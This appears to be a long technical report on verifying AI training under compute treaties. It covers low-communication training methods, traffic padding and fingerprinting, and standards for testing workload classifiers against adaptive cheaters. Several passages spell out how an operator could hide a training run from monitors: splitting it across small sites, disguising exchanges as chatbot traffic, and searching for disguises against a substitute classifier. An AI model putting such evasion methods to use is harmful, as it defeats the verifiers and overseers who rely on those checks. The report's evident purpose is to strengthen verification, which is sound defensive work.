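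Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two groups move it to 0.44 and 0.48. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. With η = 1, the new shared weight is 0.46, the plain average of the two groups' weights. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This worked better than plain averaging.

In the main 2023 experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronized every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a synchronous run with the same amount of data and computation. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, so it remained unclear whether the method would work at a useful scale.

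### Smaller, steadier and less regular exchanges

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but still sends each update in one burst. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a link that carried 1 GB per second would keep both groups waiting 140 seconds for each exchange. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

- The groups synchronize a few of the model's layers at a time, on a rotating schedule.
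- They keep training while the data travels and merge it when it arrives.
- They send each number in 4 bits.

This cut the data exchanged from 4,418 TB to 11 TB, a factor of 400, when training a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, and the loss was 2.45 either way. Sending only a few layers at once also reduced peak network demand eightfold.

SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), goes further by leaving out most of the numbers in each update. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each group saves the part it left out and adds it to its next update.

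The table applies these methods to two groups training the 70-billion-parameter model.

| What each group sends | How often | Size | Average rate in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 16-bit gradient | Every step (10 seconds) | 140 GB | 14 GB/s |
| Full 16-bit update | Every 500 steps (83 minutes) | 140 GB | 28 MB/s |
| Full 4-bit update | Every 500 steps | 35 GB | 7 MB/s |
| Sparse 2-bit update | Every 30 steps (5 minutes) | 1.9 GB | 6.4 MB/s |

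These methods still require the groups to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each group sends pieces of its weights to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups. A group that has processed more data counts for more in the merge. With eight groups and a 5-billion-parameter model, the average score on text benchmarks was 69.8, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training.

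Other recent methods make the exchanges less regular. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between exchanges during the run and needs 27% fewer of them than DiLoCo for similar performance. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) replaces the exchange among all groups with exchanges between randomly chosen groups, and reports results competitive with DiLoCo. A verifier therefore can't count on bursts of traffic at fixed intervals.

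### What rare communication costs

The most systematic measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of nine sizes, synchronizing every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than in ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
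|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and mostly shrinks as models get larger. With two groups, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training. Part of that gain comes from the outer optimizer, which also improved results when there was only one group and nothing to merge. Splitting the 10-billion-parameter run into four groups raised the loss by about 0.5% compared with using one group and the outer optimizer.

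A small difference in loss can take a lot of computation to make up. In Charles and colleagues' fit for ordinary training, loss is inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 0.0953. They increased the training data in step with the size, so computation grew with the square of the size. By that fit, offsetting a 0.3% increase in loss would take roughly 6% more computation, and offsetting the 1.1% increase for eight groups would take about a quarter more. Both estimates are rough, but they are far below the 81–93% learning penalty of the best disguise in the facility-power simulations.

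The bandwidth savings also extend to larger models, at least in simulation. Charles and colleagues estimate that to keep the chips computing half the time, ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model would need 126.5 gigabits per second between sites, while training that synchronizes every 100 steps would need 2 gigabits per second.

### The largest runs

Early real-world runs lost much more time to communication than the simulations suggest. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each, connected over the internet. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronizing.

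*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest training run so far over ordinary internet connections. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using SparseLoCo with 30 steps between communications. At least 70 participants contributed in total, but each round counted contributions from at most 20. Each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

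The model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, the model scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The two models used different data, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so these results are better evidence that the method can produce a working large model than of how much quality was lost.

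The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. That is a seventh of what Reflection AI used to pre-train Beam, and about half the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a run.

Large companies are working on these methods too. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. The system can also use spare chips wherever they are and combine different generations of hardware in one run.

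Low-communication training is not in itself a sign of cheating. An honest company might choose it because its chips are in several places or often break, or because new network cables are expensive.

### Which signatures weaken and which remain

Rare communication mainly weakens two signatures of training: heavy traffic between groups of chips and synchronization across the whole run. Within a group, each inner step still has a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, and the chips still exchange gradients or weights.

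Some signatures on individual chips might even get stronger. The training state of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 1.12 TB. Ordinary training on 512 chips could spread one copy over all of them, at 2.2 GB per chip. If the same chips form eight separate groups, each group needs a full copy, and each chip's share rises to 17.5 GB. Optimizer updates then last longer, which should make them easier for a current probe to detect.

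DiLoCo also has to store the old shared weights and the outer optimizer's momentum. Douillard and colleagues calculated in 2025 that these add two-thirds to the memory that ordinary training needs for its weights and Adam state. But if the developer keeps most of this extra data in the host computer's memory, the increase on the chips falls to about 2% for a model with 100 billion parameters.

The effect on a facility's power draw depends on where the groups are. If each group has its own building, a meter there measures a single synchronized group, and the rhythm of its training steps should still appear in the readings. A group that stops training to synchronize with the others also adds a slower pattern. One of the Covenant sites would have paused for 70 seconds about every 21 minutes, though overlapping communication with training would remove most of that pause.

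If eight equal groups share a building and step independently, their swings partly cancel. The combined swing would typically be about 35% as large as one synchronized run's (1/√8) and consist of up to eight separate lines. Kimpson and colleagues restricted their tracker to synchronous training, but their dilution test comes close to this case. The tracker flagged every window even when smaller jobs with their own cadences took 80% of the AI power, which suggests that several independent rhythms wouldn't defeat it.

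Small groups of GPUs are harder to detect. Most of the power swing comes from chips waiting for data, and eight GPUs in one server can exchange gradients very quickly, so they wait less. Their power swings may be too small for a building's meter to detect, especially if most of the chips in the building are doing other work.

### Bandwidth limits and small sites

These methods cause more trouble for rules that depend on network traffic. Scher and Thiergart consider interconnect bandwidth limits an especially promising way to classify workloads. A verifier would let, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict their link to the outside, leaving enough capacity for text but not for gradients. Enforcing the limit would require physical access and monitoring but no access to the operator's code.

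Suppose those 128 chips generate 200,000 tokens per second for users. At 4 bytes each, that is 0.8 MB of text per second. Ordinary training in the earlier example needs 17,500 times as much, so almost any bandwidth limit would stop it. The sparse updates need only eight times as much, and developers could shrink that gap by accepting some loss of quality. A limit might still work, but the verifier would have to set it close to what the service needs, and prompts with images or long documents would make that difficult.

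Seferis and Fist's crude rule has a similar problem, because a low-communication run could stay under the rule's bandwidth limit and count only as potential training.

A cheater could also exploit exemptions for small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and that a state breaking a treaty would probably try this. They conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Baker and colleagues also want verifiers to check for large, decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers.

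INTELLECT-1 shows how low such an exemption would have to be. It took about 6 × 10²² operations, enough to need approval under MIRI's draft, but each of its servers had only eight H100s, and the draft requires a monitored facility for more than 16. There is a limit to how finely a developer can divide a run, because each group normally has to hold the entire training state. For a model with a trillion parameters, that state takes up about 16 TB, which requires at least 15 servers with eight H200s each.

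Nobody appears to have tested a workload classifier on low-communication training. Chip-level classifiers may well work, since most of what they measure would be ordinary training steps, but heavy traffic between servers would no longer be a reliable signal. A first test could be fairly cheap. Researchers would record the chips in two groups during a small DiLoCo run, including several exchanges between the groups, and run the existing classifiers on the recordings without retraining them.

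## Cover traffic and what traffic analysis has learned about it

Low-communication training shrinks the network traffic that a verifier might look for. An operator could try to hide the remaining traffic with cover traffic, meaning dummy or padded messages that disguise the pattern of the real ones. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on training hidden this way. The nearest evidence comes from privacy research, where researchers have spent more than a decade padding encrypted connections and trying to infer what the connections carry despite the padding.

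### Traffic at the facility's edge

A verifier can watch the links between a facility and the outside world, or the internal network between chips. Traffic on the outside links of an honest language-model service follows its users' habits. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of records from a commercial platform, covering 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users. Demand peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and fell overnight and at weekends. The average request contained about 5,800 tokens and the average reply about 410.

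On some services, requests also come in bursts. *ServeGen* (2025) found steady arrivals for a role-playing chatbot but bursts for a general-purpose model, probably because programs were submitting requests to it in batches. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) describes batch jobs that send thousands to millions of requests at once. A verifier shouldn't count on a cheater getting such details wrong, because detailed records of real demand are now public. A crude imitation still might. In *FineServe* (2026), a standard statistical model fitted to the gaps between requests failed to reproduce the clusters of requests that arrive in the same instant.

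Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token as soon as it is ready. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that the packaging around each streamed token is about 200 bytes, roughly 50 times the size of the token itself. Streaming the 0.8 MB of text per second from the earlier 128-chip example one token at a time would therefore take about 41 MB per second, more than six times what the sparse training updates need. This weakens the case for bandwidth limits, because a limit loose enough for ordinary streaming would let those updates through. The verifier could require the service to send several tokens per message, but users would then see the text arrive in chunks.

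To pass off training exchanges as customer traffic, a cheater would have to fake a believable amount of it, at believable times, from believable customers. The content is easy to fake because encryption keeps an outside observer from telling a dummy reply from a real one. Faking the customers is harder. Nixon and colleagues found that most models get the majority of their requests from relatively few users, so a handful of very heavy customers would not look odd in itself, but each would need an account, a payment history and an address that stood up to checking.

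A company with a real chatbot business needs to fake much less traffic, because its customers already produce the daily cycle. Fake replies could also inflate the number of tokens the company seems to have served, making energy used for training look like energy used for inference. A verifier therefore can't determine the number of tokens served from encrypted traffic alone.

Published arguments about monitoring traffic at the facility's edge mostly favor the cheater. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates the effectiveness of monitoring internet traffic as "very low", against states and everyone else. It estimates that a run of more than 10²⁵ operations, split among many small sites, would need less than 40 megabits per second at each site, below the average US household's upload speed. It argues that operators could disguise traffic this light without slowing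 the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that data volumes and network addresses might reveal a split run, but that operators could probably mask the pattern. Neither paper tested a disguise against a classifier.

### Traffic between chips

Training is much more conspicuous on the internal network. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used switch records to diagnose slow jobs on a commercial training platform. The records list the sender, receiver, size and time of each transfer, but not its content. The system first groups chips that exchange data to find where each job is running. It then uses the longer gaps between transfers to find the boundaries between training steps. Finally, it uses transfer sizes to tell whether chips are averaging gradients or passing results from one part of the model to the next.

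Jiang and colleagues identified 19 jobs from one minute of records from 2,880 GPUs, and confirmed the jobs with the people running them. For a 1,024-GPU job, the timeline they reconstructed was within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

Every job on this platform was honest training, and the results show how much regularity a cheater would have to hide. *The Power of Indirection* (2026), a paper on switch design, likewise describes the usual pattern of gradient averaging as highly predictable. The results don't show that the system can tell training from inference, because the first stage would presumably group chips jointly serving one large model just as readily.

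Cover traffic can only add messages. A constant stream of dummy data could hide the rhythm of training steps by filling the gaps between them, but it would keep the links between servers busy all the time, and serving text usually needs little traffic there. The cheater would have to invent a reason for the volume, perhaps a model so large that it has to be spread over many servers. The dummy data would also compete with the real gradients for bandwidth.

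### What padding costs

The longest record of attacks and defenses comes from Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit by sending their encrypted traffic through three relays. Someone watching the user's connection can't read the packets but can see when each one passes and in which direction. In a website fingerprinting attack, the observer records many visits to chosen sites, trains a classifier on those recordings and applies it to the user's traffic.

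Constant-rate padding sends packets on a fixed schedule, adding dummies when there is nothing to send and holding real packets back when they arrive faster than the schedule allows. Dyer and colleagues proposed an early version, BuFLO, in 2012. Its successor, Tamaraw, uses a separate rate for each direction and rounds up the total length, so that many different web pages produce identical traffic. Adaptive padding adds less overhead. WTF-PAD, for example, adds dummy packets during pauses and doesn't delay real ones.

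Identical traffic makes it possible to prove a limit on any attack. If many recordings look the same after padding, the best an observer can do is name the site that most of them came from:

highest possible accuracy = recordings from the most common site ÷ all recordings that look the same.

If 100 recordings look the same and no site produced more than 25 of them, no classifier can be right more than 25% of the time on that group.

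Khajavi and Wang (2025), in *Lightening the Load*, collected the most accurate published attack on each defense.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | Dummy packets during pauses | 96.6% |
| FRONT | Random dummy packets early in the visit | 95.9% |
| Surakav | Imitation of realistic traffic, generated by a neural network | 81.5% |
| RegulaTor | Reshaping of the most revealing parts | 67.4% |
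| Tamaraw | Constant rates and rounded length | 25.3% |

The first four have no proven limit, and stronger classifiers have partly defeated all of them. Early attacks relied on features researchers picked by hand, but Sirinam and colleagues' *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) used a neural network that learned its own features from the sequence of packet directions. The attack that reached 96.6% against WTF-PAD came five years later.

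Tamaraw has held up, but it adds a lot of data and delay. At one typical setting, it sent 106% more data and made pages take 53% longer to load. Keeping the extra delay below 10% raised the extra data to 279%. Khajavi and Wang tried to reduce this overhead by switching to lighter padding once their system recognized the kind of page. With the same limit on delay, the extra data fell to 227% for pages the system had trained on, but only to 277% for new ones.

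### From the laboratory to real networks

Most of these accuracies come from clean recordings of one page at a time. In 2022, Cherubin and colleagues tested fingerprinting on the traffic of real Tor users and found it much less accurate, and effective only when the observer was looking for a few sites. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) argues that this test put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the training recordings came from the far end of the Tor network and identified only the site, not the page.

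They ran a relay for more than a year and mixed their own visits to 103 target pages with real users' traffic. The table shows the share of target visits that three attacks identified correctly.

| Attack | Laboratory data | Trained on visits from Australia, tested on visits from Canada | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 94.0% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 95.8% | 3.1% | 96.8% |
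| Holmes | 93.1% | 0.4% | 95.6% |

The two newer attacks worked about as well as Deep Fingerprinting in the laboratory but were nearly useless on an unfamiliar network, even though no one had padded the traffic. They rely heavily on timing, which differed between the two countries and which Deep Fingerprinting does not use. One of them, Robust Fingerprinting, had broken WTF-PAD. A verifier's traffic classifier could fail in the same way when moved to another data center, and an operator who controls the network could change the timing on purpose.

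An attack's alarms are also less reliable when the target is rare. If an attack finds 90% of target visits and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, 95% of its alarms are right when there are 10 other visits for every target visit, but only 15% are right when there are 1,000.

### Eavesdropping on chatbots

Researchers have since applied the same methods to language models. Encryption hides the words of a streamed reply but not the size and timing of its packets, which depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to detect the topic from the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines missed conversations and false alarms.

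McDonald and Bar Or project that an eavesdropper could pick out 5–20% of the target conversations on those 17 models with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. The test was too small to establish this, because even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off an alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, most alarms would be wrong.

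They also tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, a model that proved hard to protect:

- Adding random-length filler to each message lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%.
- Injecting dummy packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, and this method typically doubles or triples the traffic.

Grouping worked much better on most of the other models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted random filler. Mistral and xAI also made fixes, while some other providers declined or never replied.

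Chatbot traffic still leaks a lot of information. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found a full defense in only one. They identified the topics of medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy and recovered, on average, roughly 70% of the information in each conversation. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, correctly identified the model behind a reply, out of 10, 97.7% of the time and the kind of prompt, out of six, 76.7% of the time.

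This might help a verifier, because dummy replies would have to copy the fine structure of real ones. If an operator claimed to be serving a particular model, the verifier could check whether the packets looked like that model's. But the providers' new padding, which has a legitimate purpose, blurs that structure. It also makes filler a normal part of chatbot traffic, so finding some is no longer suspicious.

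### Where the analogy fails

In privacy research, the person hiding is usually an ordinary user with a slow connection, and the observer is the attacker. Here, the person hiding is a cheating operator who owns the network and has bandwidth to spare. If Tamaraw's 106% bandwidth overhead carried over, padding the sparse updates would raise their traffic from 6.4 to about 13 MB per second, or 0.1% of the 100-gigabit link that Cankaya and colleagues call typical at a data center's edge. The delay would hardly matter either, because the exchanges are rare and training can continue during them. For ordinary synchronous training, the same padding would raise traffic from 14 to 29 GB per second, more than two of those links can carry, and any delay would hold up every step.

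The cheater also has to fool only one classifier, perhaps only until the run is over, whereas a Tor user has to worry about every observer, including one who saves the traffic and tries a better attack years later. A verifier could also save its measurements and reanalyze them, but by then the operator would have the model.

The cheater, however, has to look like an honest service. Tamaraw protects a Tor user by making many pages look identical, even if the result doesn't resemble an ordinary page. A data center whose outside traffic ran at a constant rate day and night wouldn't resemble an ordinary chatbot service, which would be a reason to inspect it. The cheater therefore has to imitate the irregular traffic of real users. Surakav, the closest counterpart in the table, tries to imitate realistic traffic, and the best attack on it is 81.5% accurate. That figure doesn't transfer directly,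 because the attack had to choose among many websites rather than between training and serving. Still, constant-rate padding has the best record and is the least suited to this disguise, unless honest services adopt it to protect their users' privacy.

A verifier can also do more than watch traffic. Baker and colleagues list staff interviews and whistleblower programs alongside taps on the links between chips. An inspector could also ask to see the records of the customers said to have sent the requests. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every link out of the facility that would record traffic for later checking. The gateway would also change the timing of packets and overwrite the spare fields in their headers, to destroy any message hidden there.

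The gateway is designed to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, not to stop the work itself. It is effective only if inspectors can rule out other connections. A training run that fits inside one building has no updates to send outside, so it needs no cover traffic at the edge. The verifier could catch it while it is running only by looking at the traffic between the chips or at the chips themselves.

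## How to judge a classifier against an adaptive cheater

A reported detection rate depends on both the classifier and how hard someone tried to beat it. Machine-learning security researchers learned this as one published defense after another failed, and the testing standards they developed as a result apply to the 2026 studies of disguised training.

### Defenses that passed their own tests

Much of this experience comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 defenses from leading conferences. Nearly all the designers had already tested their defense with an adaptive attack, meaning one built specifically for it. Stronger attacks still defeated all 13. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse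 an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original tests and needed no new techniques.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 12 defenses meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking language models. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked. When Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Three of the defenses were trained on known attacks, in the hope that a varied enough set would also protect against new ones. Rahman and Tajdari retrain their classifier on recorded disguises in the same hope.

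Workload classifiers won't necessarily fail as often. An attacker can change an image with almost no effort, whereas a cheating operator still has to train a model, and most disguises use extra machine time or reduce how much the model learns. The operator also can't set the classifier's inputs directly and can only change the job and see what the sensor picks up. Malware detection is a closer comparison, because a disguised virus still has to do its damage. Even so, the record is a good reason to distrust any result based on attacks the defenders chose themselves.

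### The threat model and the worst case

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that every evaluation should start with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can refute a claim of robustness, because the defender can dismiss any successful attack as outside the defense's scope.

A cheater's goal against a workload classifier might be to train a model of a certain size by a certain date without setting off an alarm. Testers should specify whether the cheater knows only the general method or also the threshold and the classifier's internals. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming full knowledge. Testers should also specify whether the cheater can forge readings or contaminate reference recordings, and how much extra machine time it can use.

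That budget replaces the limit that image researchers set on how far an attacker may alter a picture. It gives a definition of the worst case:

D(c) = the lowest detection rate of any disguise that costs at most c.

A verifier would want D for a range of budgets, all at the same false-alarm rate. D can't rise as the budget grows, because a cheater with a larger budget can still use any disguise that fits a smaller one. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that attacks do better with a larger budget. If they don't, the tester's search was usually too weak.

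The facility-power simulations by Kimpson and colleagues fail this check in one place. Pauses between training steps hid 24% of windows at a throughput overhead of 159%, but only 12% at an overhead of 375%. A cheater willing to accept the larger overhead could use the 159% setting instead, so 12% is not the most that cheater could hide.

A cheater deliberately looks for a classifier's worst case, which is much harder to measure than its average performance. A few hundred random trials give a decent estimate of the average, but Carlini and colleagues point out that even a million have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

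A cheater can also choose a different disguise for each job. Suppose two disguises each fool the classifier on half of all jobs, but on different halves. The detection rate is 50% against either disguise alone, but zero against a cheater who picks the right one for each job. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends finding the best attack for each case before averaging. Gargiulo and Kulp ran all four of their disguises on all 17 models and published the recordings, which provide enough data to do this calculation for their classifier.

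### Who moves last

*Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defense is complete. If the defender then changes the defense, the tester has to attack the new version too.

By that standard, the most informative number from Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round is the 6% they measured before retraining the classifier. They measured the better-known 43–87% after retraining, and nobody then attacked the retrained classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp's figure of at least 98% on diluted LoRA was also measured after a repair that nobody then attacked.

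In real enforcement, though, a verifier can retrain its classifier during a long run, and the cheater can then adapt again. A fair evaluation would report the detection rate after the cheater adapts, the rate after the verifier retrains, and how long the verifier takes to discover the new disguise, record it and retrain. If that takes two months and a covert run lasts one, only the rate before retraining matters for that run.

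### What a leave-one-strategy-out test can show

A leave-one-strategy-out test shows whether a classifier can handle a disguise that was missing from its training data. But the same people devised all the disguises, using the same tools and similar ideas, so the missing disguise is often similar to one still in the training data. For instance, when Rahman and Tajdari left out their diluted LoRA family, they kept the other white-box family. A harder test would leave out a whole class of techniques at once.

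The deeper problem is that the test has no search in it. It samples from a fixed list, while a cheater keeps trying until something works. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifier caught less than half of the training in one of their 20 families. Suppose, for illustration, that each new idea a cheater tries has the same 1-in-20 chance of working that well. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

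1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50. A cheater who learns from each attempt should do better than this.

The cheater needs a way to tell which attempts worked. A copy of the classifier would be ideal, but a substitute trained on similar recordings might be enough, because attacks that fool one classifier often fool another.

Searching for a good disguise also takes little compute. All of Rahman and Tajdari's recordings took about 117 GPU-hours, which a facility with 100,000 chips can supply in about four seconds. A cheater could run a thousand times as many experiments in 70 minutes and then use the best disguise for months.

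Leave-one-strategy-out tests are still worth running. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests with fixed attacks as a useful baseline, and a classifier that fails one isn't ready for anything harder. A test of resistance would need some further steps:

1. The defenders freeze the classifier and its threshold.
2. A separate team gets the frozen classifier, chips like the operator's, and a fixed amount of time.
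3. That team looks for the disguise with the lowest detection rate at each level of cost, and confirms that the job still trains a useful model.
4. The defenders publish the worst result beside the average, with the false-alarm rate. If they change the classifier, they start again.

### The 2026 studies compared

None of the four 2026 studies that tested disguises did all of this. The table shows how much of it each one did. The third row is the signature check from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

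| Study and channel | Honest workloads | Unseen disguises | Worst case | Cost to the cheater | Adaptive adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: chip telemetry | 97.6% accuracy on new kinds of job (98.2% with disguised jobs included) | 92.2% on average (95.2% without white-box attacks) | 42.6% after retraining, 6% before | Not measured | Yes, but only against the classifier before its last repair |
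| Gargiulo and Kulp: current into one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth | 48–88%, or at least 98% with a rule added afterward | Training 28–69% slower | No, four fixed disguises |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads*: current into one chip | All honest training caught, 0.6% of decode flagged | At least 99.9% | 0% for one disguise after contamination of the reference | Not reported | No, five fixed disguises |
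| Kimpson and colleagues: facility power, simulated | At least 96% of training caught, 1% false alarms | At least 76% of windows for seven disguises | 27% of windows, 87% of runs over a day | 81–93% more training tokens for the best-hidden runs | Partly: it knows the detector but tries a limited set of schedules |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the studies used different jobs and false-alarm rates, and the highest detection rate for unseen disguises comes from a study that didn't adapt its disguises to the detector. The two lowest worst-case detection rates without tampering, 6% and 27%, come from the two studies that gave the cheater knowledge of the detector. With so few studies, some of that pattern may be chance, but it is what we would expect from the history of other defenses.

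Ordinary mistakes can inflate results even when nobody is cheating. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 prominent security papers for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In more than half, the threat model was at least partly inappropriate. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviews 72 papers on language models in the same way, using its own list of nine pitfalls.

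Arp and colleagues list choosing a threshold on the test data as a pitfall. Kimpson and colleagues did this for their five-minute windows, using the same 200 permitted recordings to set the threshold and measure false alarms. They avoided the problem in their day-long test by using separate recordings.

A classifier can also score well by learning a shortcut in the data. Arp and colleagues tested an Android malware classifier on data in which the harmless apps came from Google's store and the harmful ones from Chinese stores, and it had partly learned to recognize the store. When all the apps came from Google's store, the share of malware it caught fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

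Workload data could contain similar shortcuts. For example, the training jobs might use smaller models than the inference jobs. Rahman and Tajdari added inference on models of matching size only after their white-box round, so their earlier classifiers may have relied partly on model size.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of permitted half-minute windows. If a verifier uses it to check 100,000 chips that are all doing permitted work, the classifier will flag about 3,060 of them. If the verifier checks continuously, it will get about that many false flags every half minute.

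If 1,000 of the chips are running disguised training and the classifier catches it 42.6% of the time, one check yields 426 correct flags and about 3,029 false ones, so only 12% of the flags are right. Arp and colleagues say researchers who overlook this effect commit the base-rate fallacy.

The signature check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of monitoring. At that rate, a facility with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The estimate is very uncertain for chips that are serving users, because the test included so little decode. The upper limit for decode is 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across the facility, and a verifier can't determine from this test whether the true number is closer to that or to zero.

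A single meter for the whole building avoids much of this problem because it produces only one stream of readings. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 288 five-minute windows in a day would yield about three false alarms for the entire site.

### Pooling evidence, and when it fails

No inspectorate could investigate thousands of alarms an hour, so a verifier with chip-level sensors has to combine flags. It can count the flags on one chip over time. In the earlier example, an hour of disguised training produced about 51 flags and an hour of permitted work about four. It can also count flags across many chips, which is useful when the cheater moves a job between chips.

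Pooling results across chips can make detection very sensitive. In a facility with 100,000 chips doing permitted work, the classifier should flag about 3.06% of them. If each chip's errors are independent of the others', that share will typically vary by only 0.05 percentage points. Disguised training on 1,000 chips would raise it by 0.40 points, more than seven times the usual variation, so the verifier would notice after a single check.

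That calculation collapses if the errors are even slightly correlated. With n chips and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two, the verifier has only as much information as it would get from this many independent chips:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 means that 100,000 chips provide only as much information as about 100 independent ones. The flagged share would then typically vary by 1.7 points by chance, making the 0.40 points from the hidden run too small to distinguish from noise. Adding more chips wouldn't help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

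Errors on real chips will probably be correlated, because a large service runs the same model with the same software on many chips. If a classifier misclassifies that job as training on one chip, it will tend to do so on all of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports an extreme case. Kimpson tested the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier that was trained on examples of disguised training, and it flagged every window of declared prefill.

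The false alarms from his own signature check were correlated in subtler ways. It flagged only five of 850 decode windows, but each was the first window of a run, so a software update that restarted every server together could set off alarms throughout the building. The check also flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. A verifier who based the expected false-alarm rate on the first day would have seen 90 times as many flags as expected on the second.

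Misses can be correlated too. A cheater will use its best disguise on every chip at every hour, so if the classifier misses that disguise once, it may keep missing it. Kimpson and colleagues' facility simulation includes runs like this, which their day-long test would miss no matter how long it ran. They also warn that a real facility might have background patterns that last for weeks. If it did, the test's limit on false alarms would not hold.

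A verifier can reduce these problems by measuring false alarms at the facility itself, over many days and software versions, and by counting jobs instead of windows when weighing its evidence. Combining different kinds of sensor should also help. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a cheater would have to evade every layer of monitoring at once. If two detectors each miss 10% of disguised runs, only 1% of runs get past both when their misses are unrelated, but up to 10% could when the same disguises fool both. Chip power readings and a coil on the power cable both respond to the current the chip draws, so their misses may well overlap.

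### What hiding costs the cheater

A disguise that works can still fail as a plan if it makes the run too slow. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, on 100,000 chips. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run then takes

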